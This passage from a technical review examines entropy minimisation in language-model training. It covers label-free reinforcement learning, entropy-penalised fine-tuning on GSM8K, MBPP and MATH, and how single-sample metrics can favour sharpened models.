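This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, then to 0.83 and 0.93 if the process repeats from each new model.

He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability, that probability converges to 1. They extend the analysis to entropy-based rewards and similarly conclude that all these methods sharpen the preferences the model already has. This improves results on problems where the model's most probable answer is right but not yet dominant, and worsens them where that answer is wrong.

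This account fits their experiments, in which they trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward based on entropy. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

Lowering a model's entropy on one problem can improve its answers to others, even when the training reinforces a wrong answer. He et al. chose six problems on which the model's most confident answer was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy on each. Every copy learned to solve two unseen problems that the original model had answered wrongly. The original model's most confident sample on those two problems was already usually right, so lowering entropy helped.

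### When label-free training fails

The gains did not last when He et al. used a larger training set of about 17,000 problems. Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the problems.

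A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because padding a response with predictable tokens lowers the average. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and with a reward based on KL(u‖q), the divergence that label smoothing penalises.

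He and colleagues found that training on small datasets did not cause the same collapse. They consider label-free training useful for adapting a model to a small group of problems at test time, but not for continued improvement. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) likewise reports that entropy minimisation works best when a model's more confident answers are more often correct, and works poorly when the model lacks the relevant skills.

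Lower entropy does not always improve results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that larger drops in entropy during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are associated with worse calibration. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), an entropy bonus made a model's performance collapse during training on human preferences. Penalising entropy instead prevented the collapse in a model with 1 billion parameters, but no penalty strength gave stable improvement at 2.8 billion.

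Raising entropy can also improve a model's score. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, by Tianle Wang, discusses an earlier finding that a bonus for higher entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH problems by 27.4%. If both raising and lowering entropy can help models from the same family, some of the gain may come from side effects of brief training, such as more consistent answer formats. A gain from lowering entropy therefore does not establish that the original entropy was too high.

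### Entropy minimisation with demonstrations

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, apply entropy minimisation to supervised fine-tuning. They consider tasks such as mathematics and programming, where many solutions are correct but the training data contain only one for each problem. Their loss at each position is:

loss = −log q(y) + λ × H(q)

The argument starts from a case where every question has three possible answers, the first two correct and the third wrong. The demonstrator picks one of the correct answers at random. Training selects between the demonstrator's true distribution and a large collection of alternatives. Each alternative gives one correct answer a probability of 5/8, the other 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. The collection covers every way of choosing which correct answer gets 5/8 on each question.

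If no question appears twice in the training data, one of the alternative distributions happens to give high probability to exactly the answers in that data. The table compares this distribution with the true one. Held-out loss is the average loss on new questions.

| Distribution | Chance of a wrong answer | Training loss (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
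| Best fit to the training data | 25% | 0.470 | 1.275 | 0.900 |

Minimising cross-entropy therefore selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. Adding the entropy term reverses the choice once λ is above about 1.08.

The example is an unusual kind of overfitting because the selected model is overconfident, with a held-out loss higher than its entropy, yet has more entropy than the true distribution. It puts too much probability on the demonstrated answer and some on an answer that is never right. Lowering entropy corrects both errors here because the only lower-entropy candidate happens to be the true distribution. Held-out cross-entropy would also identify the right model, so the problem is fitting single demonstrations too closely.

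A small change to the candidate models changes the outcome. Suppose each instead gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.9, the other correct answer 0.1 and the wrong answer zero. The model whose favoured answer matches the training data has a training loss of 0.105 and an entropy of 0.325, so it scores better than the true distribution under the new loss for any positive λ. It never gives a wrong answer, but its held-out loss is 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 for the true distribution.

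### From entropy to the number of possible outputs

Dhanakshirur and colleagues derive the penalty from the support of a distribution, meaning the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A model whose support contains only correct answers can never give a wrong one. They therefore prefer the model with the smallest support among those that allow all the demonstrated answers.

The size of the support is hard to use in training because it changes in jumps. They replace it with a smooth family of measures:

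S_α(q) = (Σ q(y)^α)^(1/(1−α))

This quantity approaches the number of outputs in the support as α approaches 0, and the exponential of the entropy as α approaches 1. For a uniform distribution over k outputs, it equals k for every α. In the three-answer example, the true distribution has a value of 2 in both limits. The model that best fits the training data has a value of 3 as α approaches 0 and 2.46 as α approaches 1.

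They prove that minimising −log q(y) + λ × S_α(q) finds a model with an arbitrarily low error rate, with high probability, given enough demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grows, λ must increase without limit and α must shrink towards 0. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The demonstrator gives only correct answers, and its exact distribution is among the models that training can choose.
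- The candidate models have only a finite number of support patterns, where a pattern specifies the support for every question.
- Every probability is either zero or at least some fixed value η.

The number of demonstrations required grows with 1/η². Even for the three-answer example, the proved bound requires about 980,000 demonstrations to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, although the number actually needed may be far lower.

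The assumptions do not fit a language model that uses softmax. Because softmax never outputs a zero, every such model has the same support, which includes all the wrong answers. A penalty on support size would be the same for every candidate and have no effect. Such a model also cannot match a demonstrator that never makes mistakes. Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that η is so small for language models that the guarantee would need far more data than anyone could collect.

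Their experiments also favour values of α far from the case the theorem covers. On school mathematics, values from 0.5 to 2 all worked about equally well. At α = 0.1, a weak penalty gave accuracy no better than the baseline, and the strongest penalty pushed it below the baseline. At α = 0.25, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 18.8%. The theorem gives a reason to look at entropy minimisation, but it cannot explain why the ordinary entropy penalty worked.

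### Results on mathematics and code

The experiments used fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters for school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP), and with 7 billion for competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one greedily decoded answer, averaged over three or five random seeds.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Best penalty | Strongest penalty |
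|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.1 | 58.2 (λ = 8) | 58.2 (λ = 8) |
| MBPP | 52.7 | 57.1 (λ = 1) | 53.8 (λ = 6) |
| MATH | 42.0 | 47.2 (λ = 4) | 46.7 (λ = 8) |

These scores use greedy decoding, so temperature cannot explain the gains. The gains were about twice as large when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, but Dhanakshirur and colleagues point out that part of that difference comes from sharper sampling. On GSM8K, the penalty raised the sampled score by 19.0 points. Switching the unpenalised model from sampling to greedy decoding would provide 10.9 of those points without any change to training.

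The test sets were small, with 500 problems for GSM8K and 200 for each of the others. The best penalty for each benchmark was chosen using those same problems, so the peak figures are somewhat optimistic. On GSM8K, however, accuracy rose at every step from λ = 0 to λ = 8, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain there.

### Scores before fine-tuning

The larger problem is that the baseline in each experiment is the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reports much higher scores for the same models before this fine-tuning: 73.2% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MBPP for the smaller one, and 75.5% on MATH for the larger one. Those tests used different prompts and sets of problems, so the comparison is approximate, but the higher scores suggest that fine-tuning damaged all three models and that the entropy penalty undid only part of the damage.

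The gradient may explain how lower entropy improves results, because a large entropy term can reverse the update from a demonstrated token that the model considers improbable. In one example, the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each, and the demonstration contains one of the less likely tokens. An ordinary step of size 1 raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.9 and lowers the preferred token's by 0.8. The entropy term instead raises the logits of tokens that are already probable. With a weight of λ = 8 on that term, the combined step lowers the demonstrated token's logit by 0.43 and raises the preferred token's by 1.86.

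A strong entropy penalty can make a model learn less from demonstrations that differ from what it would have written. That would help if the model's own solutions were better than those in the training data, which is plausible for models that Alibaba had already trained extensively to solve mathematics problems. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps might preserve the models' existing ability equally well. Testing the models before fine-tuning, and applying the entropy term to them without demonstrations, would help show whether the penalty works by preserving that ability or because lower entropy itself improves results.

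Dhanakshirur and colleagues ran a control to test their explanation. They trained the smaller model to give only the final number on GSM8K, so each problem had one acceptable output. If the penalty works by removing probability from wrong outputs when several are right, it should not help in this setting. Accuracy rose only from 11.2% to 12.9% at λ = 2, a gain they attribute to chance, and fell to 5.6% at λ = 8.

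This fits both their explanation and the alternative. Without written reasoning, the model got almost nine in ten problems wrong, so its existing preferences were no longer worth preserving. The analysis by He and colleagues would also predict that sharpening a model does harm when its top answers are mostly wrong.

### Why single-answer scores can favour sharpening

The main results in this group all use metrics that score one response at a time. These metrics can improve while the model gets worse by other measures. Suppose every problem has two candidate answers, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on 60% of problems and 0.3 on the rest. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.2.

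| Measure | Original | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy of one random sample | 48.0% | 53.6% |
| Pass@10 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Loss on the correct answers (nats) | 0.79 | 1.77 |

Sharpening raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.88 on the first group of problems and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.014 on the second. Overall accuracy with a single sample improves because the first group is larger. With ten samples, the original model almost always finds the correct answer at least once in both groups, while the sharpened model rarely finds it in the second.

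Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only pass@1, so it is unclear whether their method would help a model that can make many attempts. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments give reason to doubt that it would, because pass@1 rose while coverage fell. Carlsson and colleagues tested hyperfitted models only with greedy decoding, and note that sampling from them without raising the temperature may give nearly the same text every time.

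The entropy-minimising loss can suppress good alternatives even when the training data contain them. Suppose two continuations are equally common after some context and both lead to correct solutions. With λ = 8, the loss is lowest when one has probability 0.985 and the other 0.015. The expected held-out loss triples, from 0.69 to 2.12 nats, but accuracy does not change. If a solution involves ten such choices, the original distribution has 1,024 equally likely routes, while sampling from the sharpened one gives the same route 86% of the time. On a problem where that route fails, most further samples would repeat the mistake.
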